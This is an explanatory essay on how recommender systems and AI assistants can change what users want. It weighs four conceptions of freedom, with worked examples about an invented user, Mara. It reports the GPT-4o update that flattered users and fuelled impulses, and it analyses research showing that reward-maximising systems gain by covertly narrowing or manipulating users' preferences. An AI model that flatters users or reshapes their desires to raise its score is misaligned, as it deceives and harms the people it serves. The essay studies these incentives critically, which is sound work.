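# Which conception of freedom AI systems should protect when they change what users want

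## How AI systems change what users want, and four ideas of freedom

A recommender system chooses which items, such as posts, songs or films, to show a person and in what order, as on the YouTube homepage. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers in conversation. Both can affect what their users later want, as well as supply what they already want.

This is a problem for the operator, meaning the company or body that runs such a system and can change how it behaves. The obvious criterion for training, constraining or judging the system is whether it gives users what they want, but a system that can change wants can also do better on that criterion by leaving users with wants that are easier to meet. Many people would say that such a change threatens the user's freedom, but they don't all mean the same thing by freedom, and the protection a user gets depends on which meaning the operator adopts.

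Mara, an invented user, opens an evening assistant on her phone when she gets home from work. It ranks a handful of things she could do that night, discusses them with her, and remembers what she said and did on earlier evenings. Afterwards she rates it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In January Mara wants to practise the cello, cook, see friends, read novels and watch comedy clips. By June she wants the clips and not much else, she takes up nearly everything the assistant suggests, and her ratings are higher than ever. This is an example of narrowing, a change that leaves a user wanting fewer things, or only things that are easy to supply. We can't tell from her ratings whether the assistant caused it or she just had a tiring spring.

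### How a recommender ranks items

Platforms keep many details of their recommenders private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common design from company posts, leaked documents and papers by platform staff. The recommender starts with every item it could show, and automated filters remove those that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then narrows the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A slower, more accurate model scores each of these, the recommender sorts them by score, and a final step adjusts the order so that one author or topic does not fill the top of the list.

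The operator's criterion sits in the score. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on, actions that the industry lumps together as engagement. The score is mostly a weighted sum of those estimates:

score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + …

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a simplified version that weights a like at 1, a comment at 3 and a share at 10, then adds 4 times the expected viewing time. It deducts points for the probability that the item is clickbait, low-quality news or from a fake account.

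X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions and the same weighted sum in the notes to the code for its "For You" feed. In August 2026 the company also released the actual weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that release, the model now makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. The figure for reports is so large because the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. The chance that a given person reports a given post is tiny, so with a small weight, reports would barely affect the sum.

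Suppose Mara's feed has two candidates, a recording of a cello recital and a post calling the cello a waste of a childhood. With X's weights and some made-up probabilities, four of the terms come out like this:

| Action | Weight | Recital: probability | Recital: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
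| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.167 | | 0.248 |

The insult scores higher than the recital, even though Mara is four times as likely to like the recital and five times as likely to report the insult. None of the four terms represents whether she wants to be someone who argues about cellos.

That last want is a higher-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. The desire for the cigarette is a first-order desire. Brown, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, argues that behaviour is poor evidence of higher-order desires. Suppose a user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The log records the same twelve seconds whether he enjoyed the video, hated it, thought it a waste of time, or stopped because his spouse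 started talking to him.

An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, shows the gap between how much people scrolled and how much they wanted to. The researchers offered people screen-time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

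An assistant composes its answers, so user feedback mainly enters earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model answers, much as the weights in a feed's ranking shape what the feed shows.

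In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained with an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI was diagnosing its own mistake, without an experiment to isolate the effect of the ratings, but the mechanism is plausible because users rate an answer by how it feels at the time. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI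 conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Where a desire can change

Selection has the best experimental evidence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently in part because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. The study measured political attitudes, not desires in general, but deciding to follow an account is close to wanting to see more of its posts.

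Repetition changes what users want through habit. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which preferences shape behaviour and behaviour produces new preferences. If Mara watches clips every night because they come first on the list, she may come to prefer them, and the system then ranks clips even higher based on her viewing history.

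Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suspect a related loop on X. They compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the ones that the algorithm promoted from among these posts tended to conflict slightly with them (−0.15). They suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm counts each reply as a strong sign of interest, and it then shows them more annoying posts. This loop is a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested causally.

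Framing can change what a user wants without changing the options. An assistant can describe the same cello practice to Mara as "forty minutes of scales" or "the piece you loved in March". Flattery can also change what she wants, as when she says she is too tired to play and a model whose training rewarded agreement tells her she has earned a night off. Memory can make these changes last. If the assistant has stored "prefers clips on weekdays", it may keep suggesting clips first long after the mood has passed. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

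### Why no setting leaves desires alone

Users have no finished set of desires that a cautious operator could serve without changing any of them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review several decades of work in psychology, economics and sociology and find that preferences come in layers. Mara has short-term wants (the sofa), goals (getting through a difficult sonata), commitments tied to her sense of who she is (a person who plays), and values that change slowly, such as achievement or kindness. These can conflict on a given evening, and an assistant that serves one may be working against another.

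The layers also change over time. People plan to be patient, then take the immediate reward when it is available. Hunger and scarcity change what they want within hours, and ageing changes it over decades. Choosing itself often leads people to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less.

The findings on measurement are the most awkward for an operator. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate. Preferences also differ depending on whether researchers ask people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People seem to form many preferences on the spot, using cues in the question. So if the assistant asks Mara "practise or relax?", the question may help create the preference she reports.

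Even a chronological feed influences users, because it favours whoever posted last, and a random list still puts something first. Since the operator can only choose which influence to have, Kanwal and Tran propose limits on influence instead of a ban.

Some desires are harder to change than others. Making a choice changes preferences mainly where they were already weak or uncertain, and the X experiment changed people's policy priorities but not their party allegiance.

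### Effect, incentive and intention

Complaints about manipulative technology often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The assistant's effect on Mara's desires is the difference between what she wants now and what she would have wanted without it. The baseline is what would have happened without the assistant. Nobody can observe it, so finding an effect requires a comparison, ideally a randomised one like the experiment on X.

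A narrowing incentive is the gain in score that a criterion gives a system for narrowing its users' desires. Suppose Mara accepts a suggestion to practise the cello on three evenings in ten and a suggestion to watch clips on nine in ten. If the assistant is scored on accepted suggestions, its score can be up to three times as high once she gives up the cello for clips. Anyone who knows the scoring rule and a few such acceptance rates can calculate this incentive. It is a property of the criterion, so it exists whether or not the assistant ever manages to change what Mara wants.

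An intention to change what users want belongs to someone who aims at that change, such as a manager who orders it. People disagree about whether a program can have intentions, but a discussion of effects and incentives can usually set that question aside because they do not depend on the answer.

Actual cases show that intention, incentive and effect on users' desires don't always occur together. In 2018 Black users of Netflix reported recommendations that seemed tailored to their race. Brown treats this as an unintended by-product of a system that used whatever patterns predicted engagement. With GPT-4o there was an incentive to please users, but OpenAI says it did not intend to make the model flatter them. OpenAI documented a change in the model, not in its users, so the effect on their desires remains unknown. An operator who says nobody meant any harm has addressed the intention but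 not the incentive or the effect.

### Four conceptions of freedom

In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin divided ideas of freedom into negative ones, about the absence of obstacles, and positive ones, about being in control of one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) also describes the legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum's later proposal that every claim about freedom has the same form: someone is free from some constraint to do or become something. Conceptions of freedom differ in what they count as the person, the constraint and the goal, and their defenders have long disagreed about whether a person can become freer by wanting less. Four conceptions matter for systems that change desires.

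On the desire-satisfaction conception, you are free to the extent that nothing stops you from getting what you actually want. A man who wants only to spend Sunday at home with a book is free that day, even if a strike has stopped every train.

Under the opportunity-set conception, you are free to the extent that options are open to you, whether or not you want them. A driver at a crossroads with no roadblocks is free to go left, right or straight on, even if she only wants to reach the tobacconist on the right.

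According to the non-domination conception, you are free to the extent that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with your choices. A tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim is unfree, even if he is kind and never does.

Under the autonomy-of-process conception, you are free to the extent that you could accept how your desires came about if you knew. For example, if a woman takes up running because a friend frightened her with a made-up medical statistic, her desire to run is unfree if she could not accept the trick once she learned of it.

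### Who has to choose

Designers usually choose first, when they set the ranking weights, often without thinking of it as a choice about freedom. X's code gives replies a weight of 5 and adds 15 to that weight for original posts between people who follow each other, so a designer had to decide how much conversation among acquaintances should count. Such decisions can completely reorder a feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order had no correlation with the engagement order.

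The criterion auditors are told to check determines what information they must request. Ratings may be enough to audit satisfaction, but to audit unchecked power, auditors need to know who can alter the weights and who can stop them. Even the most generous access is partial. When X opened its ranking algorithm to the public, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

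Once regulators write a criterion into law, it is slow to change. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in the draft that Franklin and colleagues quote, prohibits systems that use subliminal techniques in order to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. This prohibition does not mention desires, and Mara's turn to comedy clips would probably fall outside it.

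## Testing whether a criterion rewards making users want less

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether wanting less makes a person freer. One well-known exchange concerns a tennis court with a locked door.

### Hobbes and the tennis court

In 1645 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and the bishop John Bramhall, both royalist exiles from England's civil war, discussed freedom at the Marquess of Newcastle's house in Paris. Each then sent Newcastle his views in writing. Hobbes's text came out in 1654 without his permission. According to Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile*, a French friend who knew no English had given his copy to a translator, who published it.

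Hobbes and Bramhall mainly disagreed about free will. Hobbes thought that earlier causes fix everything a person decides, while Bramhall thought that a free choice needs more than one real possibility. One example in their debate was a man deciding whether to play tennis who doesn't know that someone has shut the court. Hobbes held that the shut door is no impediment to the man until he has a will to play. If he decides to stay at home, then on Hobbes's view he has lost no freedom, because nothing has stopped him from doing what he wanted.

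This roughly fits Hobbes's general account, on which liberty is the absence of external obstacles to action. A man in ropes lacks the liberty to walk, while a lame man has the liberty and lacks the power. (The man in ropes is a slightly awkward example for Hobbes, who doesn't stop to ask whether he wants to walk.)

The view has some appeal because a locked door doesn't frustrate people who never try to open it. It also matches what an operator can most easily observe. If Mara never asks her assistant about the cello, the log contains no failed request, whether she has lost interest or given up hope.

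### Berlin's reply

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, attacked the same idea in John Stuart Mill, whom he took to define freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. By that definition, a man who can do little of what he wishes could become free just by wishing for less. A tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes and embrace the life he had designed for them would also count as their liberator. The subjects would no doubt feel free, but Berlin called what the tyrant had created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

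He added a commercial version in brackets, in which a "hidden persuader" does the same to his customers. In the 1950s the term meant an advertiser who worked on buyers' unconscious motives, so the argument covered companies long before they had recommender systems.

Berlin made this mistake himself in the 1958 version of the lecture, where he described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. He later withdrew that description because it implied that people could become freer by wanting less. In the 1969 text, a person is unfree to the degree that others prevent him from doing what he could otherwise do, whether or not he wants to do it. Traces of the old view remain, as when Berlin goes on to measure oppression by the part other people play in frustrating a person's wishes.

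Berlin illustrates the objection with a man who has a wounded leg. The man can stop the pain by healing the wound, or by cutting off the leg and training himself to want nothing that requires one. In another example, someone escapes an enemy by going indoors and locking every entrance. He may be freer than if the enemy had caught him, but he is hardly freer than if he had beaten the enemy. If he keeps retreating, he ends with no room, which is why Berlin says that the logical end of this strategy is suicide. Berlin considers the strategy a dignified form of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having.

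In *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, Spisiak (2023) reads this as a contrast between choice and renunciation. He takes Berlin's freedom to be about obstacles to choosing, and a captive who renounces his desires to be free only metaphorically. A Stoic would say the captive is literally free, and much of the disagreement is about whether the Stoic is right.

Berlin's objection doesn't distinguish between a man who changes his own wishes and a tyrant who changes them for him. An operator is in the position of the tyrant, who is much harder to defend than the man.

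### Pettit's prisoner

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defends the non-domination conception of freedom, set out Berlin's objection in six steps in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011). Imagine a person with two options, A and B, and someone else who is ready to obstruct A but not B. In paraphrase, the steps are:

1. Suppose that a person has a free choice between A and B as long as nobody obstructs the option she actually prefers.
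2. Then she is unfree if she prefers A.
3. In the same situation, she would be free if she preferred B.
4. So she can make herself free by coming to prefer B, without doing anything about the person who obstructs A.
5. But this is absurd, because nobody becomes free just by falling in with the people who would obstruct her.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Let A be life outside prison and B be life in a cell. A prisoner who wants to leave is unfree. If he comes to prefer the cell, the supposition implies that he has become free, even though he is still locked in and his sentence is no shorter.

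Steps 2 to 4 follow from step 1, so the argument depends on step 5, which is an appeal to intuition. Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, finds it compelling, more so than Pettit's companion argument about people who avoid interference by charming whoever could interfere with them. A follower of Hobbes could still reject it by saying that the contented prisoner is free, and that anything wrong with his situation is an injustice or a waste of a life, not a lack of freedom. This position is consistent, but an operator who adopted this sense of freedom would have a criterion that gives a system full marks for making prisoners content.

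Few people can decide to love prison, but this practical objection to step 4 doesn't defeat the argument, which requires only that the prisoner would be free if his preference changed, however that happened. The difficulty of changing one's own desires gives people some protection in ordinary life, but less against a system that chooses what they see first every evening, words the choice for them and remembers how they answered.

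### Counting how likely interference is

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson's *Freedom from Fear* (2007) proposes a different measure of freedom, on which people are unfree in proportion to the chance that someone will actually interfere with them. This is sensible up to a point. Any passer-by could attack you on the way to the shops, but where the law works reasonably well almost none will, and it would be strange to call everybody unfree because of such unlikely attacks.

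Pettit's objection is that this chance depends partly on what a person is likely to choose, which lets adaptation back in. Take two options again, and write the expected interference as

expected interference = P(she chooses A) · P(interference if she does) + P(she chooses B) · P(interference if she does)

Suppose that a user faces a 0.1 probability of interference if she chooses option A and 0.9 if she chooses option B, and that she chooses each half the time. Her expected interference is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. If she stops choosing B, it falls to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, even though others are just as ready to block B as before.

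In a real improvement, by contrast, she keeps choosing as before, and the people who block B mostly stop.

| Situation | How often she chooses A / B | Interference with A / B | Expected interference | Plain average over the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She stops choosing B | 1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Others mostly stop blocking B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

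Expected interference is 0.1 in both of the last two rows, whether she lost her interest in B or other people stopped blocking B.

The last column shows one way to repair the measure, which is to drop the probability that she tries something and keep the probability that others interfere if she does. The average then stays at 0.5 when she gives up on B and falls only when the blocking stops. The repair also keeps the sensible part of the original idea, since a passer-by is very unlikely to attack you even if you walk past him. But the plain average gives an obstacle to something she would never want to do the same weight as an obstacle to the project she cares about most, and many people will find that hard to accept.

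Operators already use measures that work like expected interference, such as the share of user requests that a system fails to fulfil. If an assistant fails at one in ten requests for something to watch and nine in ten requests for help finding a music teacher, a user who makes both requests equally often has a failure rate of 50 percent. If she stops asking about the teacher, the rate falls to 10 percent, which looks on a dashboard like an improvement in the product.

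### The case for wanting less

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in the Roman Empire, is the best-known defender of wanting less. He held that people become free by removing their desires rather than satisfying them. He thought that a person's judgments and desires are her own, but that other people partly control her property, reputation and even her body, so setting her heart on such things gives those people power over her.

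Berlin concedes much of this. A tyrant can threaten a man with prison, or with the loss of his property or the people he loves, but can't make him obey if he no longer cares about any of them. The man has gained real resistance to threats, not just a pleasant feeling, and a richer man with many more options might still give in to them.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's version, in his book on education, *Emile* (1762), calls for a balance between desires and powers. The truly free man wants only what he is able to do, and does what he wants. People are miserable when their desires exceed their powers, so they do better to give up the excess. But Rousseau doesn't tell them to want as little as possible, because someone whose desires fell below his powers would leave some of his abilities unused and would not enjoy his whole being. By that standard, Mara gains nothing when she loses interest in a cello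 she is able to play.

Richard Arneson's *Freedom and Desire* (1985) examines whether a person's freedom depends on what she wants. One reason to think it does is that merely counting options gives strange results. Suppose the shop on Mara's corner adds forty flavours of crisps on the same day that somebody closes the only road to the town where her sister lives. She has more options than before, but few people would say she has become freer, presumably because she cares about her sister and not about crisps. But if a measure of freedom takes account of what she cares about, it can change when her cares change. Anyone who answers the adaptation problem by declaring desires irrelevant therefore has to accept that Mara became freer that day.

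Treating an addiction also reduces what a person wants. If a treatment ends a smoker's unwanted craving for cigarettes, she can still buy them, but most people would say that she is freer. Berlin cites an older example from Plato, who reports the playwright Sophocles as saying that old age had freed him from love, which he compared to a cruel master. Berlin accepts that this experience is as real as escaping from a human slave owner. But he objects to treating the giving up of desires as an increase in liberty, however much serenity or strength it may bring.

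Berlin also suspects that doctrines that recommend wanting less flourish when the outside world has become unusually harsh. The Stoic ideal in Greece followed the fall of the independent democracies to Macedon, and similar ideals appeared in Rome after the end of the Republic and in the German states after the Thirty Years War. Three cases prove little, and explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. But if Berlin is even partly right, people who report wanting very little may have few options, and an operator should be careful about taking their contentment as good news.

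Most of this case is about people who change themselves. Epictetus trained himself, and the smoker sought treatment. We can admire both without crediting a third party who changes someone's desires without being asked. If a master had drugged Epictetus into contentment, a Stoic would have no reason to thank the master for freeing Epictetus.

Rousseau is the difficult case. In *Emile*, the tutor secretly arranges the boy's surroundings so that the boy always believes he is in charge, while wanting only what the tutor wants him to want. Rousseau knows that this is a very complete form of control and recommends it anyway. However, he recommends it for a child, whom somebody has to bring up in one way or another, whereas Mara is an adult who downloaded an app.

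### When adapting adds an option

Adapting to other people can also make someone freer, even by Berlin's standards. Pettit's example, as Danaher reports it, is a person who makes herself an acceptable companion for a friend's weekend hike. Like the prisoner, she has adapted to what someone else wants, but she can now join the hike, which she couldn't do before, and can still stay at home if she prefers. The prisoner's change of heart left his options unchanged.

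So it helps to list what a person can do before and after the change, and to leave what she wants off the list. The smoker arguably gains an option. While the craving lasted, an evening without a cigarette was out of her reach however much she wished for one, and now she can have it or buy a packet. (Berlin would not call this a gain in political liberty, because he counts only the obstacles that other people create.)

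Some people want to lose a desire even though losing it gives them no new options. A man might ask his friends to help him get over a woman who has married someone else. He may gain some peace of mind, but he'll have no more options than before. It would still be odd to say his friends had reduced his freedom, since he asked for their help and knows what they are doing. A test for operators has to include whether the person asked for the change and knows how it is being made, because a list of options doesn't show this.

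### The two questions

The test therefore puts two questions to any criterion that an operator might use:

1. Does it reward, ignore or penalise covert narrowing, meaning narrowing that the user neither asked for nor knows about?
2. Does it permit requested narrowing, meaning narrowing that the user asked for, such as help in losing a craving?

To answer the first question, hold everything else fixed and change only the desires. Write S(W, O) for the score that the criterion gives when the user's wants are W and her open options are O. If covert narrowing shrinks her wants from W to W′, then

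narrowing incentive = S(W′, O) − S(W, O)

A criterion rewards covert narrowing if the result is positive, ignores it if the result is zero, and penalises it if the result is negative. Some criteria depend on other facts, such as who has power over the user or how her wants came about, and the score should also include those. Lower expected interference is better, so under that criterion the system gains 0.4 when the woman stops choosing B, whereas under the plain average it gains nothing.

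A criterion that neither rewards nor penalizes covertly narrowing what users want is safer than one that rewards it, but it doesn't prevent it. If two actions earn the same score, the system will choose between them on some other basis. That could easily be effort, and it usually takes less effort to stop mentioning a hobby than to help someone take it up.

The second question is needed because the first is too easy to satisfy alone. If an operator forbade the system ever to let a user's wants decrease, that rule would penalise covert narrowing heavily enough, but it would also stop an assistant from helping a smoker to quit. A criterion permits requested narrowing if an assistant that helps when the user asks scores no worse than one that ignores her. If the criterion is a rule and not a score, it must allow the help.

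The request has to come from the actual user. Berlin warns against a "monstrous impersonation" that equates what a person would choose if he were different with what he really chooses. He had in mind governments that bully people in the name of their "true" selves, but a product team could make the same mistake without bullying anyone. If the team trims Mara's interests because it has decided that deep down she would like a simpler life, she still hasn't requested the change.

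The two questions don't settle every case. An assistant might openly tell Mara that she has taken on too much and should drop something. If she agrees, she knew about the influence but didn't ask for it, so the change is neither covert nor requested. Friends often do this, and people disagree about how much of it they want from software. A worse case is an assistant that covertly influences her until she asks it to help her want less. The test allows this change because she requested it. To rule this out, a criterion would have to cover how the request came about.

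The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the contented prisoner is free. A follower of Hobbes or a Stoic who considers the prisoner free can still agree that the jailers should get no credit for his freedom.

### Mara's four wants

For this test, suppose Mara wants only four things, fewer than she wanted in January: to sing in a choir, go running, learn Spanish at the local college, and watch comedy videos. An option counts as open if she can do it as things stand, regardless of who or what is responsible when she can't. Running and videos are open to her. The choir has closed its online sign-up, and Mara doesn't know that the director makes room for people who write to her. The Spanish class is full, and neither Mara nor the assistant can change that this spring.

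The assistant has four possible actions.

| Action | What Mara then wants | What is then open to her |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Choir, running, Spanish, videos | Running, videos |
| Open the choir | Choir, running, Spanish, videos | Choir, running, videos |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | Running, videos | Running, videos |
| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | Choir, running, Spanish | Running, videos |

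To open the choir to Mara, the assistant writes to the director with her permission and gets her a place. To end her interest covertly, it stops showing her anything about singing, calls the Spanish course "the one that's always full", and puts a run or a video at the top of the list every night until she stops asking about the others.

The last action starts when Mara says she keeps watching videos until midnight and would like to stop wanting to. The assistant suggests other things to do at the end of the evening and occasionally checks that she still wants the help. It doesn't block the videos.

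The first and third rows have the same open options and differ only in what she wants, so the difference between their scores is the narrowing incentive. The first and second rows differ only in what is open, so the difference between their scores is the reward for helping her. For the second question, the right comparison is between helping her with the videos and doing nothing when she has made the same request in both cases. That request expresses a higher-order desire, which is not one of the four wants in the table, and the answer may depend on whether the criterion counts such desires.

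The example assumes that every action works, although an assistant that tried to talk Mara out of singing might well fail.

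## Using desire satisfaction as the criterion

An operator who uses the desire-satisfaction conception as a criterion has to turn it into a score. The simplest score is the share of Mara's desires that she can satisfy. The table gives this share and two alternative scores for each of the assistant's four possible actions. A desire counts as satisfied if the option she wants is open.

| Action | Share satisfied | Number satisfied | Satisfied minus unsatisfied |
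|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 of 4 = 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Open the choir | 3 of 4 = 75% | 3 | 2 |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | 2 of 2 = 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | 1 of 3 = 33% | 1 | −1 |

On the first score, the assistant does best by covertly ending Mara's interest in the choir and Spanish. The narrowing incentive is 50 points, twice what the assistant gains by getting her into the choir, the only option listed that gives her something new to do. Helping her stop wanting to watch videos, as she asked, scores lowest because it removes one of the two wants she could satisfy and leaves her able to satisfy only one of the remaining three. The criterion rewards covert narrowing and doesn't permit requested narrowing, which is the worst possible result on the two questions.

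Counting higher-order desires improves the second answer a little. Once Mara has asked for help, she has a fifth desire, to stop wanting videos. If the assistant ignores her, she satisfies two desires out of five, or 40 percent. If it helps, she satisfies two out of four (running, and being rid of the craving), or 50 percent. This assumes that a desire still counts once it is satisfied. If it doesn't, helping scores only 33 percent, again less than ignoring her. But the assistant could tell her that everybody needs to unwind and that she should stop worrying about it. If she believes this, she is back to satisfying two desires out of four, so talking her out of the request scores as high as granting it.

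If we count satisfied desires instead of taking the share, the assistant gains nothing from covert narrowing, because Mara can satisfy two desires both before and after it. But the assistant can score well by planting desires that are very easy to satisfy. If it gets her to care about a daily horoscope, a streak counter and eight other trivial things that it can supply at will, the count rises from two to twelve, whereas the choir would have added one. Planting these desires also raises the share, from 50 to 86 percent.

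The last column subtracts the number of desires she can't satisfy from the number she can, so covertly ending two interests scores the same as opening the choir. An operator could also weight each desire by its strength, but then the assistant could raise the score by strengthening desires that are easy to satisfy and weakening those that are hard to satisfy.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

These scores describe a single moment, but a real system acts repeatedly on a person who changes in the process. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical model of this situation, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

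An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of steps the system plans for. Chess fits this model well because nothing that happens on the board changes what counts as winning.

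A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states, each written θ. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens to her, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The value of an action therefore depends on which θ the operator uses to judge it, and the model doesn't specify which one to use.

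In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Bob starts in a natural state, in which he values being shown the videos at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the operator judges each step by the desires Bob has at that step, and that doing nothing is worth zero. If the system shows him videos at every one of n steps, it pays the cost once and collects the benefit every time after that:

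total = −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

The total is −100 after one step, zero after two, and positive from the third step on, so for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Measured by his original desires, the same policy is worth −100 × n after n videos.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Most people will side with the original Bob. But if the videos were of opera, which Bob couldn't stand at first and then came to love, the system would look more like a good friend. The mathematics is the same in both stories, so the operator has to decide on grounds outside the model which influence is legitimate.

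The paper's Theorem 1 generalises Bob's arithmetic. Suppose a person can have either of two reward functions, and that she moves from the first to the second only if the system takes a particular action, after which she can't go back. Work out the best average reward per step that the system could earn in the long run after changing her, judged by her new desires. Then work out the best it could earn without ever changing her, judged by her old ones. If the first average is higher by some margin, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes her. The one-off cost of changing her doesn't matter, however large it is, because the system can spread it over as many steps as it needs. (Bob's case falls just outside the theorem, since he recovers when left alone.)

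Suppose, with made-up numbers, that getting Mara into the choir would keep her score at 75 percent every evening. Wearing down her interest in singing and Spanish would instead hold her score at 40 percent for twenty evenings and then raise it to 100 percent. Compared with the choir, this loses 20 × 35 = 700 points over the twenty evenings and then gains 25 points an evening, so it breaks even 28 evenings later. An assistant that plans more than 48 evenings ahead therefore gets a higher total score by wearing down her interests than by getting her into the choir.

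### Planning less far ahead

Shortening a system's horizon helps prevent some kinds of influence, including slow campaigns like this one. A system that trains over five steps can't carry out a strategy that takes ten. Other influence is possible within the horizon, but the horizon ends before later reward makes up for the initial loss, as with the first video shown to Bob.

But a short horizon can also hide harm. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people distrust the recommendations later, and a system is rewarded for avoiding it only if its horizon is long enough for the lost trust to lower its score. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Changing the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another, so an operator can't make a system safe just by choosing the right horizon.

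This choice matters in practice. Recommenders have traditionally tried to satisfy users' current desires, but reinforcement learning for long-term engagement was already becoming more common by 2022, with published work from YouTube and Meta. Those systems are rewarded through clicks and similar signals, which reflect what users want when they give them, so they come close to the rule that rewards converting Bob.

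### Whose desires to count

If judging each step by current desires gives a system a reason to change them, the obvious fix is to use other desires. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including the one that fails for Bob. In the table below, xₜ is what happens at step t, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that step, and R(xₜ; θ) is how someone in state θ values it. Σ sums over all n steps, and the scores are expected values. The last two columns show how the rules apply to Mara, assuming she would have kept all four of her wants without the assistant.

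| Whose desires count | Rule | Covert narrowing | Requested narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her current ones | Maximise Σ R(xₜ; θₜ) | Rewards it | Penalises it |
| Her final ones | Maximise Σ R(xₜ; θₙ) | Rewards it | Penalises it |
| Her initial ones | Maximise Σ R(xₜ; θ₀) | Ignores it | Permits it |
| Those she would have had without the system | Maximise Σ R(xₜ; θ), averaged over the states θ she might have been in at step t without the system | Ignores it | Permits it |
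| A privileged set, θ* | Maximise Σ R(xₜ; θ*) | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Her current ones, one step at a time | Maximise R(xₜ; θₜ) at each step separately | Rewards it if it pays at once | Penalises it if it costs anything tonight |
| Her current ones, with a ban on influence | Maximise Σ R(xₜ; θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as it would have without the system | Forbids it | Forbids it |
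| Those of every version of her | Every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | Ignores it | Permits it unless a version of her objects |

Judging by final desires has some appeal because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But this rule makes it even easier for the system to gain by converting Bob. A single video turns him into someone who values that video at +100, so the system benefits from converting him even if it plans only one step ahead. The usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it and being affected by it.

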